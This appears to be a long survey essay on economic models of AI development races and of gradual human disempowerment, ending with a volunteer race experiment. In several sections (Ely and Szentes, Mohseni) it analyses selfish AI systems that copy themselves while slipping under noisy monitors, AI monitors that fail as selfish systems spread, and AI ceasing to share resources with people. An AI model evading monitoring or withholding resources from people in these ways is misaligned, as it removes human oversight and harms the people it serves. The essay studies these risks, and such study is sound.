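| Firms | Share spent on speed | Average time to AGI | Chance of doom | Chance of doom if the pool doubles | Payoff each firm expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 4.3 years | 11.6% | 9.0% | +54 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.3 years | 21.4% | 20.8% | +15 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.0 years | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
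| 5 | 56% | 1.8 years | 27.8% | 28.2% | −11 |
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 years | 29.9% | 30.4% | −20 |

When more firms compete, each shifts more of its resources to speed because it has more to lose by being slow. A firm with no rivals that slows down only waits longer for its prize. If one of ten competing firms slows down, the main effect is to improve the other nine firms' chances of winning, and it lowers the risk only in the one case in ten where it would have won.

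The critical size here is three. With five firms, each expects to lose 11 by racing, but a firm that dropped out while the other four kept racing would expect to lose 23, so none drops out. If all five spent only 23% on speed, as a single firm would, each could expect to gain about 4.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but that they lower the risk of doom when the market is below the critical size and raise it when the market is above. In a market with few firms, extra resources can let developers spend more on safety as well as on capability. In the example, the direction of the effect depends on whether firms expect to gain or lose from AGI. When they expect to gain, impatience pushes them toward speed, and extra resources weaken that push by shortening the wait. When they expect to lose, they want to delay AGI. Extra resources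 mean it will arrive soon whatever any one firm does, so holding back delays it less and firms take more risk. The effect is small with these numbers, except for a single firm, and its real size would depend on how safety spending reduces risk in practice.

A policy that restricts computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with few firms and lower it in a market with many. A model of catastrophic risk can't show whether governments should want fewer firms, because it leaves out the benefits of competition.

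The game again resembles a prisoner's dilemma, but no strategy is strictly dominant. UChicago Harris reports that if one company could convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and that this can leave all of them better off. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, rivals would not respond to such a commitment. The commitment must be convincing because a firm that only promised to go slower would still gain by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita suggested that this is one reason AI companies might ask for regulation that binds the whole industry.

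A company that is unusually worried about catastrophe may still behave much like its competitors. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models developers who decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it to compete. Tighter restrictions make the technology safer but less powerful. In every equilibrium where developers don't choose at random, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if they differ in how they weigh winning against catastrophe.

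### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

In these models, developers go too fast because each wants to beat its rivals and ignores the part of the danger that falls on them. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes with a numerical model of three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In the model, three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems that already exist. In the main scenario, the first effect is much larger. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three labs to the same share, set at the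 level best for them jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

Gan measures a lab's reluctance to wait by how much an extra month must reduce the danger before the lab will accept the delay. Impatience alone explains very little of this reluctance, because future gains lose only 0.25% of their value per month. A lab that counts just a third of the danger it creates will want three times as much safety, or 0.75%. But at the speed the labs choose, they still don't wait even though one more month would cut the accumulated danger by 8.3 percentage points, so the rest of their reluctance must come from the contest to be first.

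This calculation is limited evidence about real labs. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model produced that figure. Any part of that half that impatience and ignored danger could not explain was therefore attributed to the contest. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with over 90% in the main scenario. The contest's share is smaller if the ignored danger is removed first. Averaged over both orders, it is 44% in the 25% case and 65% in the main scenario.

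The model supports the finding that having more labs is more dangerous. Adding labs makes each one less willing to wait. But if each new lab also adds its own source of danger, each lab may put a smaller share of its computing power into research, and total risk rises mainly because there are more labs.

### When a disaster hurts only the team that caused it

In evolutionary models, developers copy strategies that have done well for others instead of calculating their own best choice. A strategy therefore spreads if it earns more than average.

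In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams must complete a certain number of development steps to reach a goal. At each step they can follow safety precautions, which costs more and takes longer, or skip them. A team that skips them adds a risk of disaster, but only for itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and customers may find out that a team ignored safety and refuse its product.

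A simplified race shows what such a population might do. Two teams compete for a prize of 100. If both are safe or both unsafe, each has an even chance of winning. An unsafe team always beats a safe one but has a probability *d* of a disaster that destroys its prize.

Suppose *d* is 30%. Against a safe rival, a team gets 50 on average by being safe and 70 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, it gets 0 by being safe and 35 by being unsafe. Being unsafe is therefore a dominant strategy. If both teams follow it, each gets 35 instead of the 50 it would get if both were safe, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

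If *d* is 60%, an unsafe team gets 40 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would get by being safe. Against an unsafe rival, it still does better to be unsafe, with 20 instead of 0. This makes the race a coordination game, whose outcome depends on how many teams start out safe. If more than two thirds do, safe teams earn more and others copy them. If fewer do, unsafe behavior spreads until every team earns 20 instead of 50.

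Both results assume that the fast team takes the whole market. If there were a 40% chance that customers would discover a team had skipped precautions and all switch to its rival, being safe would be the dominant strategy even at a disaster risk of 30%. An unsafe team would expect 42 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it could get by being safe. The threat of being found out works less well against the kind of disaster in the other models, which also destroys the team's rivals and customers.

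People may not copy success as these models assume, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants responded to their opponent's previous move and that those who had fallen behind were more likely to act unsafely.

### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter anyone

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers would not slow down, however bad the possible disaster. Its players are two states, but the same reasoning could apply to firms.

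An AI system worth V is safe with probability π. Deploying it costs I, and a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with human values, costs each player D. The follower keeps a fraction S of the market. The player who deploys first, the leader, therefore gets

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower gets

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The disaster term is the same in both. When a player compares leading with following, it cancels, and leading is better whenever V is above

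I/[(1 − 2S)π].

However large D is, this threshold doesn't move.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 20, D is 500 and the follower gets nothing. A player prefers leading to following once V is above 25, but deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above 150, and the two players gain jointly only if V is above 275. The paper calls the range between 25 and 150 the "suicide region", where players deploy at an expected loss. Raising D enlarges this region because it raises the V at which deployment is worthwhile but not the V at which players deploy.

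However, the cancellation depends on comparing leading with following, which makes sense only if one of the two players is going to deploy now. That comparison leaves out the possibility that both wait, which could benefit both under the paper's assumption that research time makes AI safer. The table includes this possibility for a system worth 100. Each player gets zero if both wait, and has an even chance of being first if both deploy.

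| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −40 |
| **A deploys** | −40, −100 | −70, −70 |

A player that expects its rival to deploy will deploy too, since deploying then yields −70 and waiting yields −100. A player that expects its rival to wait will also wait. This is a coordination game, and waiting is better for any player that thinks its rival has more than a three in seven chance of waiting.

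If the system is worth 200, a developer that deploys alone gains 40, and if both deploy, each loses 30. Deploying is then a dominant strategy, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. This is a good argument if the system is worth 200, but it is much weaker at 100, where a believable promise would be enough for a pause to work.

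The paper also explains how worry about safety can lead developers to race. If a developer thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, then with D at 500 it sees a benefit of 50 in deploying first, even if the system has no commercial value. This "saviour premium" grows with D. If two developers each believe their own system is safer, both see a benefit in deploying first, though at least one of them is wrong.

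### When developers can see each other stop

Most of these models let developers choose only once, but real developers can watch their rivals and change their minds. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms each keep developing until they choose to stop for good, and each immediately sees if the other has stopped. Development may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and only the more advanced firm's progress adds to the danger.

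A firm whose rival has stopped weighs its own profit growth against the risk. If another month of work would permanently raise its profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster, it continues. If the rival's progress would cancel most of that gain, both firms might be better off stopping together, but neither will stop first. Once the risk rises above 3% a month, a firm prefers to stop if its rival does, but it still prefers to continue if its rival continues, because stopping alone would cost it market share without removing the danger.

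Rising danger can turn the race from a dilemma into a coordination problem, as it did in the simplified race between safe and unsafe teams. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms that can see each other's actions perfectly and know each other to be rational never go past the point where the risk overtakes the gain, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will see it and stop too. If firms have too little trust in each other's rationality and learn of a stop only after a delay, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

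This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the two models are about different knowledge. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are but can't react to what the rivals do next, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped and can respond.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, models firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the leading firm is ahead of it. Firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. When the danger is intermediate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is.

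A firm's profit in this model grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does. If safety advances at a fraction *g* of full speed, two evenly matched firms that have just reached the safety limit are better off pacing than racing when the effective yearly risk of disaster is above

(1 − g)(α − β).

With α at 25%, β at 20% and *g* at one half, this comes to 2.5% a year. At a risk of 2% a year, each firm would rather both race than both slow down, so no promise between them would help. The calculation includes only the firms' lost profits. Everyone else might consider a 2% yearly chance of disaster far too high, but they are in the same position as workers whose employers both gain from automation.

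### Does the winner really take all?

Many arguments for racing depend on second place being worth almost nothing. *Strategic Preemption* sets the follower's share close to zero on the assumption that the first AGI will dominate every field. Critics can object that this is a guess about technology that doesn't exist yet. A follower might copy the leader's methods or serve different customers. A developer that expects to make good profits in second place has less reason to cut its safety tests.

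*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the usual argument that racing is the dominant strategy for competing countries, then disputes the payoffs behind it. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

The size of the prize matters in the models, as the critics argue. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with five teams, μ at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, halving enmity lowers the risk of disaster from 80% to 60%. In the pre-emption example, giving the follower a quarter of the market raises the value at which players deploy from 25 to 50. For players to wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together, the follower would need about 45%. In Gan's extreme case, every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research adds to the danger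 of all of them, so they slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Real labs publish late and leave things out, so the effect would be weaker.

Sharing the prize reduces racing in these models, but labs can race even when the winner doesn't take everything. In Gan's main scenario, only half of what each lab has at stake is a prize the labs compete for. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has no final prize. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and firms still race permanently when the danger is low.

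*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, adapts Armstrong's model so that the loser ends up with 70% of the winner's consumption. In a worked case with a modest gap between the teams, the chance of survival is about 25%, compared with 67% on the path a planner would have chosen. The case is extreme, since consumption grows a millionfold, but it shows that a fairly generous second prize may not be enough. A larger lead helps more, because a team that is far enough ahead can choose the planner's level of safety and still win.

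Developers may also race because they overestimate the prize for winning. If so, better evidence about what second place is worth could slow them down without a tax or a treaty. This would work best when the danger is already high enough for restraint to be an equilibrium. When the danger to the firms themselves is low, ordinary competition for customers is enough to keep them racing.

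## Can people keep influence over the economy and the state when AI outcompetes them?

Besides risking an accident, an AI race could slowly erode people's influence, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, these institutions will need people less, and competition will reward the first ones to stop relying on them.

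### How people could lose influence gradually

People steer the economy deliberately when they strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also steer it without trying, because firms need workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers' pay about 60%, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it.

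Governments also depend on people, both for taxes on their work and to serve as police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and had automated police would need its citizens even less.

Harmful ideas have tended to disappear with the communities they ruined. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken if AI systems write and spread much of what people read, because a harmful idea could then survive without healthy human communities.

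A firm that has people review every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and the same is true of armies. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which makes them easier to replace.

When people lose influence in one area, they can lose it in another too. For example, a company can spend its AI profits on lobbying for looser rules. A remedy in one area can also move the problem to another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them.

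Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so wages and economic growth would not reveal the loss. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

The argument mixes claims about equilibrium with claims about selection. An equilibrium claim is about what a firm or government gains from a choice, given what others do. A selection claim is about which firms, states or ideas survive and spread over time.

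| Step | Kind of claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and states gain by handing decisions to AI | Equilibrium | Customers, courts or voters make human control worth its cost |
| A government that doesn't need its citizens gains little by serving them | Equilibrium | Citizens can still remove or obstruct it |
| Institutions that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't | Selection | Slower institutions survive because the law protects them or rivalry is mild |
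| Harmful ideas spread more easily through AI systems | Selection | People or developers filter them out |
| Losses in one area speed up losses in the others | Feedback between areas | One area stays strong enough to repair the others |

Even if every firm would gain by removing people from its decisions, some firms that keep them might survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* notes that evolutionary models can preserve strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

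Kulveit and colleagues make their case without a formal model. Governments might also notice the problem and act. Sahoo (2026) doubts this, arguing that governments deal with visible crises before hidden structural risks, and that this helps create a self-reinforcing equilibrium in which people lose their say over how society uses its resources.

### Machines that make more machines

Ely and Szentes (2024) model the selection claim mathematically in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. Firms in their model use machines and a fixed supply of electricity to produce output. The software in each machine determines how that output is split between copies of the machine and goods for people. In the efficient economy, each machine makes exactly one replacement for itself, and the rest of the output goes to people.

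They look for a Walrasian equilibrium, a set of prices at which supply equals demand and no firm could earn more by choosing differently at those prices. They then suppose that a few machines have slightly altered software and ask whether these machines multiply faster than the rest.

If buyers can tell exactly what each machine's software does, the efficient economy can withstand machines that copy themselves too much. Buyers pay nothing for these machines, so firms have no reason to give them the electricity to make extra copies. But if all machines sell for the same price, the ones that make extra copies spread even when buyers can identify them.

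Now suppose that buyers see only a noisy measure of how many copies a machine made. They cannot distinguish a slightly selfish machine from an efficient one with an unlucky reading. If a machine makes *h* copies and the measurement error is never more than *a*, its line grows in each generation by a factor of at least

h × G(1 + a − h),

where G gives the probability that the error is small enough for the reading to look normal. This is the worst case for the selfish machine, in which buyers destroy every copy with a suspicious reading.

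Suppose the error is at most 0.1 either way, and that larger errors are steadily less likely. A machine that makes 5% too many copies gives a suspicious reading 12.5% of the time. Its growth factor is 1.05 × 0.875, or 0.92, so it dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many gives a suspicious reading only 0.5% of the time. Its factor is 1.005, so it spreads. As the deviation shrinks, the risk of detection falls much faster than the gain.

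Better measurement doesn't remove the problem. If the largest error were ten times smaller, the machine making 1% too many copies would die out, but one making 0.01% too many would spread. Ely and Szentes prove that, however precise the signal, machines make only machines and people consume nothing in the only stable equilibrium.

Better measurement does slow the spread of selfish machines, which the stability test doesn't take into account. In the example, the fastest-growing selfish machines would need about 140 generations to double their numbers relative to the efficient ones. With measurement errors ten times smaller, they would need about 14,000.

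The efficient economy is still an equilibrium in this model, but it cannot survive selection among machines. This result depends on the assumptions that each machine installs its own software on every machine it makes and that people cannot rewrite that software. Real developers, however, can retrain or withdraw a model.

The proof also requires small deviations to be almost undetectable. If every error within the range were equally likely, the machine making 1% too many copies would give a suspicious reading 5% of the time. The formula would then give 0.96, which no longer shows that the machine spreads.

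### When would an AI keep sharing with people?

Some economists hope that people will keep their bargaining power because AI will continue to depend on them. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) works out how dependent AI would have to be for people to keep that power. Mohseni models AI systems as if they pursued goals, without making claims about their internal workings.

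People and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI produces at its full rate only if people get at least a share x̄, enough to sustain human workers and institutions. Otherwise it produces a fraction θ of that rate, so θ measures how independent of people it is. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources, because that is all their cooperation is worth to it. If people need a share *x*ₕ to be as well off as they were before AI, then both sides can gain only if

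θ < 1 − max(x̄, xₕ).

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands. In Mohseni's formula, people then need 20% of the resources to match their old standard of living. Let x̄ be 5%. If the AI could produce 70% as much without people, it would give them up to 30%, so a deal could leave people at least as well off as before. If it could produce 90% as much, it would give them no more than 10%, and people would have about 62% of their former welfare.

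The condition does not include the AI's capability, so a far more capable AI has the same reason to share, as long as it depends on people to the same degree. This suggests that governments should track both what AI can do and how much of its supply chain still needs human work.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose a breakdown in cooperation would leave them with half the welfare they had before AI, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. The AI then needs to offer them only slightly more than that. Both sides prefer this deal to a breakdown, but people are much worse off than if AI had never existed.

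Competition among AIs can help people. If several AIs bid for people's cooperation, they raise their offers until the winner gains nothing. With θ at 70%, people would get the full 30% and be about 23% better off than before AI. With θ at 90%, they would still get only 10%, because competition can raise the price of human help up to its full value but cannot increase that value. The price may not rise if the bidders are copies of one model and bargain as a single party.

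People also compete with one another. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can make them bid against each other until each is no better off than it would be without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of chips might therefore stay prosperous long after most people had lost their bargaining power.

People also have leverage if they can harm the AI, for example by shutting down data centers. Once the AI no longer needs people at all, the people in this example would need the ability to destroy more than 20% of what it could produce. A threat of fixed size becomes less effective as the AI's output grows.

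Without leverage, people depend on the AI caring about them. How much it must care depends on what else it could do with the resources. If its goals can never be fully satisfied and it keeps getting better at pursuing them, the alignment required approaches perfection. Mohseni acknowledges that imperfect alignment could be enough if technology raised what people can do with resources as fast as what AI can do with them, because people would then need a smaller and smaller share. That would be difficult if people's need for land, food and energy stopped shrinking.

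Selection among AIs makes it harder to sustain their care for people. An AI that leaves 20% of its resources to people grows more slowly than one that leaves them nothing. To stop the second kind from spreading, the chance of catching it multiplied by the share of resources it then loses must be at least 20%. If monitors catch half of these systems, each one caught must lose at least 40% of its resources.

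If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as selfish systems spread among them. Suppose the monitors would catch 80% of selfish systems if all the monitors were aligned, and each system caught loses half its resources. Selfish systems then die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more.

Mohseni's selfish AI takes everything at once, which should make it easier to notice. Ely and Szentes's result suggests that a system that leaves people 19% instead of 20% could be harder to stop, even though a much smaller penalty would deter it.

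The conclusion that people lose their leverage depends on AI becoming independent of them, which Mohseni assumes but does not prove. That might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. If it is coming, people who expect worse terms later may halt AI development, even when continuing could benefit both sides. A commitment device that guaranteed people a future share could prevent this. People would get better terms by negotiating it while AI still needed them.

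### Why strong and weak parties might not trade

An AI can stop being useful to people without taking anything from them. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI systems each decide how much of their money to spend on one another's products. Each party gets back the money it spends on others' products only if others buy from it, so it has to consider both what a dollar buys today and how much money it will have in the long run.

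Suppose A and B start with half the money each. A dollar spent at home gives its owner a benefit of 1, and a dollar spent with the other party gives 1.8. The table shows the long-run benefit per round to A and then to B, with the total stock of money set at 1.

| | B buys from A | B keeps to itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys from B** | 0.9, 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| **A keeps to itself** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

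This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a party that sells without buying ends up with all the money. Both parties therefore refuse to trade and get 0.5 instead of 0.9.

If a dollar spent with the other party gave 3 instead of 1.8, mutual trade would give each party 1.5, and the game would become a coordination game. Refusing to trade is always an equilibrium, but Cai and colleagues prove that trade between two parties can be one only if it at least doubles what each gets for its money.

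They also consider two powerful AI systems and two less capable humans, where any buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human. In every equilibrium, the AIs and the humans do not trade with each other. An AI doesn't buy from a human because it could get more by spending the money on itself, and a human doesn't buy from an AI because the human would never see the money again.

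This result depends heavily on fixed prices. In an ordinary market, people who couldn't sell their work would lower their prices until somebody bought it. The model rules this out by fixing what a dollar buys from each seller. It also counts only long-run benefits, although a sick person may reasonably buy medicine from an AI company even if the money never returns.

The economics writer Noah Smith, whose view Mohseni discusses, argues that trade between people and AI could continue even if AI is better at everything. Because the amount of AI is limited, it may pay to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. Smith notes that this may not hold if people can turn energy into more computing power, because using energy that way may become more profitable than using it to keep people fed.

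In Cai and colleagues' model, people can still trade with one another, so the lack of trade with AI businesses would not by itself make them poorer than they were before AI. They would be worse off if AI businesses also outbid them for the land, energy and materials they need.

### Does rivalry make states treat their citizens worse?

States compete as well, and a state that loses may not survive. At a July 2025 workshop on what might follow AGI, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on how this competition affects citizens. According to an attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), MacInnes argued that a state's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well the state competes, so competition selects among institutions over time. A technology that seems harmless can therefore lower welfare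 if it gives an advantage to states that treat their people badly.

Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk's argument was obvious or plainly wrong. Its premises are easy to accept, but its conclusion follows only if the technology favors harsh institutions. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states once had strong competitive reasons to educate their people and extend political rights, because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. The fear is that AI could reverse these incentives.

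Formal work on conflict gives MacInnes and Dafoe some support. Levine and Modica argue in *Conflict and the Evolution of Societies* that conflict favors institutions that maximize "free resources", the output left after a society has paid for subsistence, incentives to work, transfers and its elites. Their *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* has a model in which conflict tends to produce one dominant state when outsiders have little influence. In their simple example, that state has high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. If AI replaced workers, a state could produce without spending money to feed and motivate them, so the most competitive state might spend very little on people.

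Liam Patell of the research organization GovAI replied to MacInnes at the workshop. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete.

The number of rival states could affect how much each state can spend on its people. Suppose each state produces 100, needs 30 to keep its people alive, and can divide the other 70 between arms and improving their lives. An attacker wins only if it has more than twice the defender's arms. Against one rival, a state that spends 35 on arms is safe whatever the rival does, and it can spend 65 on its people. Against two rivals that might attack together, it needs to spend 70 on arms, which leaves only the 30 that keeps its people alive.

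If AI meant that a rival no longer needed its population, the rival could spend all 100 on arms. The defender would then need to spend 50 on arms and could still spend 50 on its people. But if AI also let an attacker win with only slightly more arms than the defender, the defender would have to spend everything on arms.

The two-state case may fit AI better than it fits most of history, because the United States and China lead in AI. Rivalry also affects how quickly states adopt new technology. *Technological Change and the International System* found that over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states.

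However, a state that is able to treat its citizens well may still have no reason to. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions the idea that foreign rivalry makes rulers extract more from their people, because competition inside a state already leads rulers to maximize their resources. If that is right, a stable peace would protect citizens from the demands of war but not from a government that no longer needed them.

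Citizens could also lose influence because the state becomes too weak. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn that AGI could strengthen surveillance and control, but could also make private groups so powerful that governments lose their legitimacy. People who kept their votes would then have a say in a government that could do little for them.

### Which of these losses could coordination prevent?

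Joe Carlsmith's talk at the same workshop, *Can Goodness Compete?*, distinguishes two easily confused problems. One is a negative-sum contest, such as an arms race, which ends in a Pareto-dominated outcome that every competitor would like to escape. Competitors could solve this problem with agreements they trust and can enforce.

Good values may also be a handicap. Schaeffer's notes describe the "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that people with good values can copy whatever works for their rivals and so have no built-in disadvantage. Carlsmith thinks this may not hold. A group that refuses to lie, or that spends resources on protecting vulnerable people, may lose to one that doesn't. In the extreme case, a competitor wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It has no reason to agree to restraint because it likes how the contest is going, so others would have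 to prevent or limit that kind of competition.

Firms that automate too much for their own good have a coordination problem, as do two states that would both rather spend less on arms. If an AI neither needs people nor cares about them, the problem is conflicting interests rather than coordination, because every resource it leaves to people is a loss to it. Interests also conflict when a ruler gains by taking more from citizens. Ely and Szentes's model economy has both problems. Its human owners would all prefer machines that produce goods for people, but an agreement among them would work only if they could detect the machines that don't.

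A treaty or an industry pact could therefore prevent some of the losses that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not all. To prevent the rest, people would need to keep some leverage or build AI that reliably serves them.

### Property, votes and AI advisers

Several critics expect people to keep their influence even if AI does most of the work. The economist Robin Hanson, as Mohseni reports, argues that law accepted by all parties matters most. People could then live on income from what they own, as retired people do now.

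Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce the law. If people have no leverage, the enforcer must be an AI that cares about them, or the AIs must be built to obey the law. Either way, people again depend on alignment.

A large population of AIs would need rules about who owns what, if only to avoid fighting one another. Those rules might protect human property, with each AI respecting it because other AIs would retaliate if it didn't. But this would be a coordination game, so AIs could also settle on rules that protect only their own property, and those could be just as stable. People would be safer if their holdings were hard to separate from everyone else's, for example because people and AI-run firms held the same kinds of shares.

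Owning AI systems may not give people control over them. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen the view that people will control AI systems because they own them. Mowshowitz answers that many owners will let their systems act on their own because this is more efficient, and that owners who refuse will lose to those who don't. Owners might still receive the profits, but they would lose most of their say in how the economy develops. People who own little would have neither the profits nor the say.

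Votes don't depend on work the way wages do, and people could vote to tax AI profits. The comparison with oil states may also overstate the danger. Mowshowitz agrees with most of *Gradual Disempowerment* but doubts that the link between taxes and representation is crucial, alluding to the many Americans who pay no federal income tax and still vote. Norway became a major oil exporter and remained a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers.

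But Norway's government still needed people to staff its offices, courts and police, whereas a highly automated state might not. Mowshowitz thinks people's influence depends largely on what they could do if the government ignored them, such as refuse to work or rebel. If AI made both ineffective, elections would have to survive without the threat of either, and no country has yet tested whether elections can. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, about a workshop held in May 2026, lists as an open question what the political equilibrium would look like once people are no longer necessary.

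The most direct way for people to keep up with AI might be to have AI work for them. Carlsmith expects human labor to become uncompetitive in the long run but points out that human values might remain competitive. An AI assistant could earn money, negotiate and follow politics for its owner as skillfully as any rival system. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests.

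This would address one of the main problems, that people are too slow to take part in decisions made at machine speed. It requires assistants that are faithful to their owners and about as capable as the systems companies and governments use. If rich people had much better assistants than everyone else, the assistants could widen existing differences in power.

In a coordination game, good advisers could help by finding out what others intend to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would help only if they could make agreements with one another that their clients could not break.

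## Do people, firms and AI systems behave as these models predict?

The models of racing and automation assume that players know their payoffs and choose the action with the highest payoff. Researchers can test this on people and AI systems by setting the payoffs themselves. Testing it on firms is harder because nobody sees what a firm would have earned if it had chosen differently.

### A race between paired volunteers

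In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online volunteers and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe company earned 2.4 and the Safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

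The player who had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30% chance of a setback.

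Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not in the main regressions, which account for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

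The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted. Most clearly, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after an opponent's Unsafe choice. The preregistered statistical model allows for some pairs being more inclined to take risks throughout. In that model the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

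Falling behind gives the paper its title, but the evidence about it is more fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is significant in one full version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another that differs only in omitting each player's first choice (p = 0.113). By contrast, among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the race, so none of these links shows that one move caused the next.

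### What a player out for money would have done

Fernández Domingos and Han calculated how many points a player can expect if players can only choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. The race lasts nine rounds on average. In the results below, *p* is the maximum risk.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

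Against a Safe rival, Unsafe has the higher payoff when the maximum risk, *p*, is below about 0.515, the point where 121.6(1 − *p*) equals 59. Against an Unsafe rival, it has the higher payoff when *p* is below about 0.921, where 68(1 − *p*) equals 5.4. All-Unsafe is therefore the only equilibrium when *p* is below 0.515. Between 0.515 and 0.921, all-Safe and all-Unsafe are both equilibria, and above 0.921 only all-Safe is.

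The 10% group was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because two players who both chose Unsafe could expect 61.2 points each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by both staying safe. Two players earn more points by both staying safe only when the maximum risk is above about 13%.

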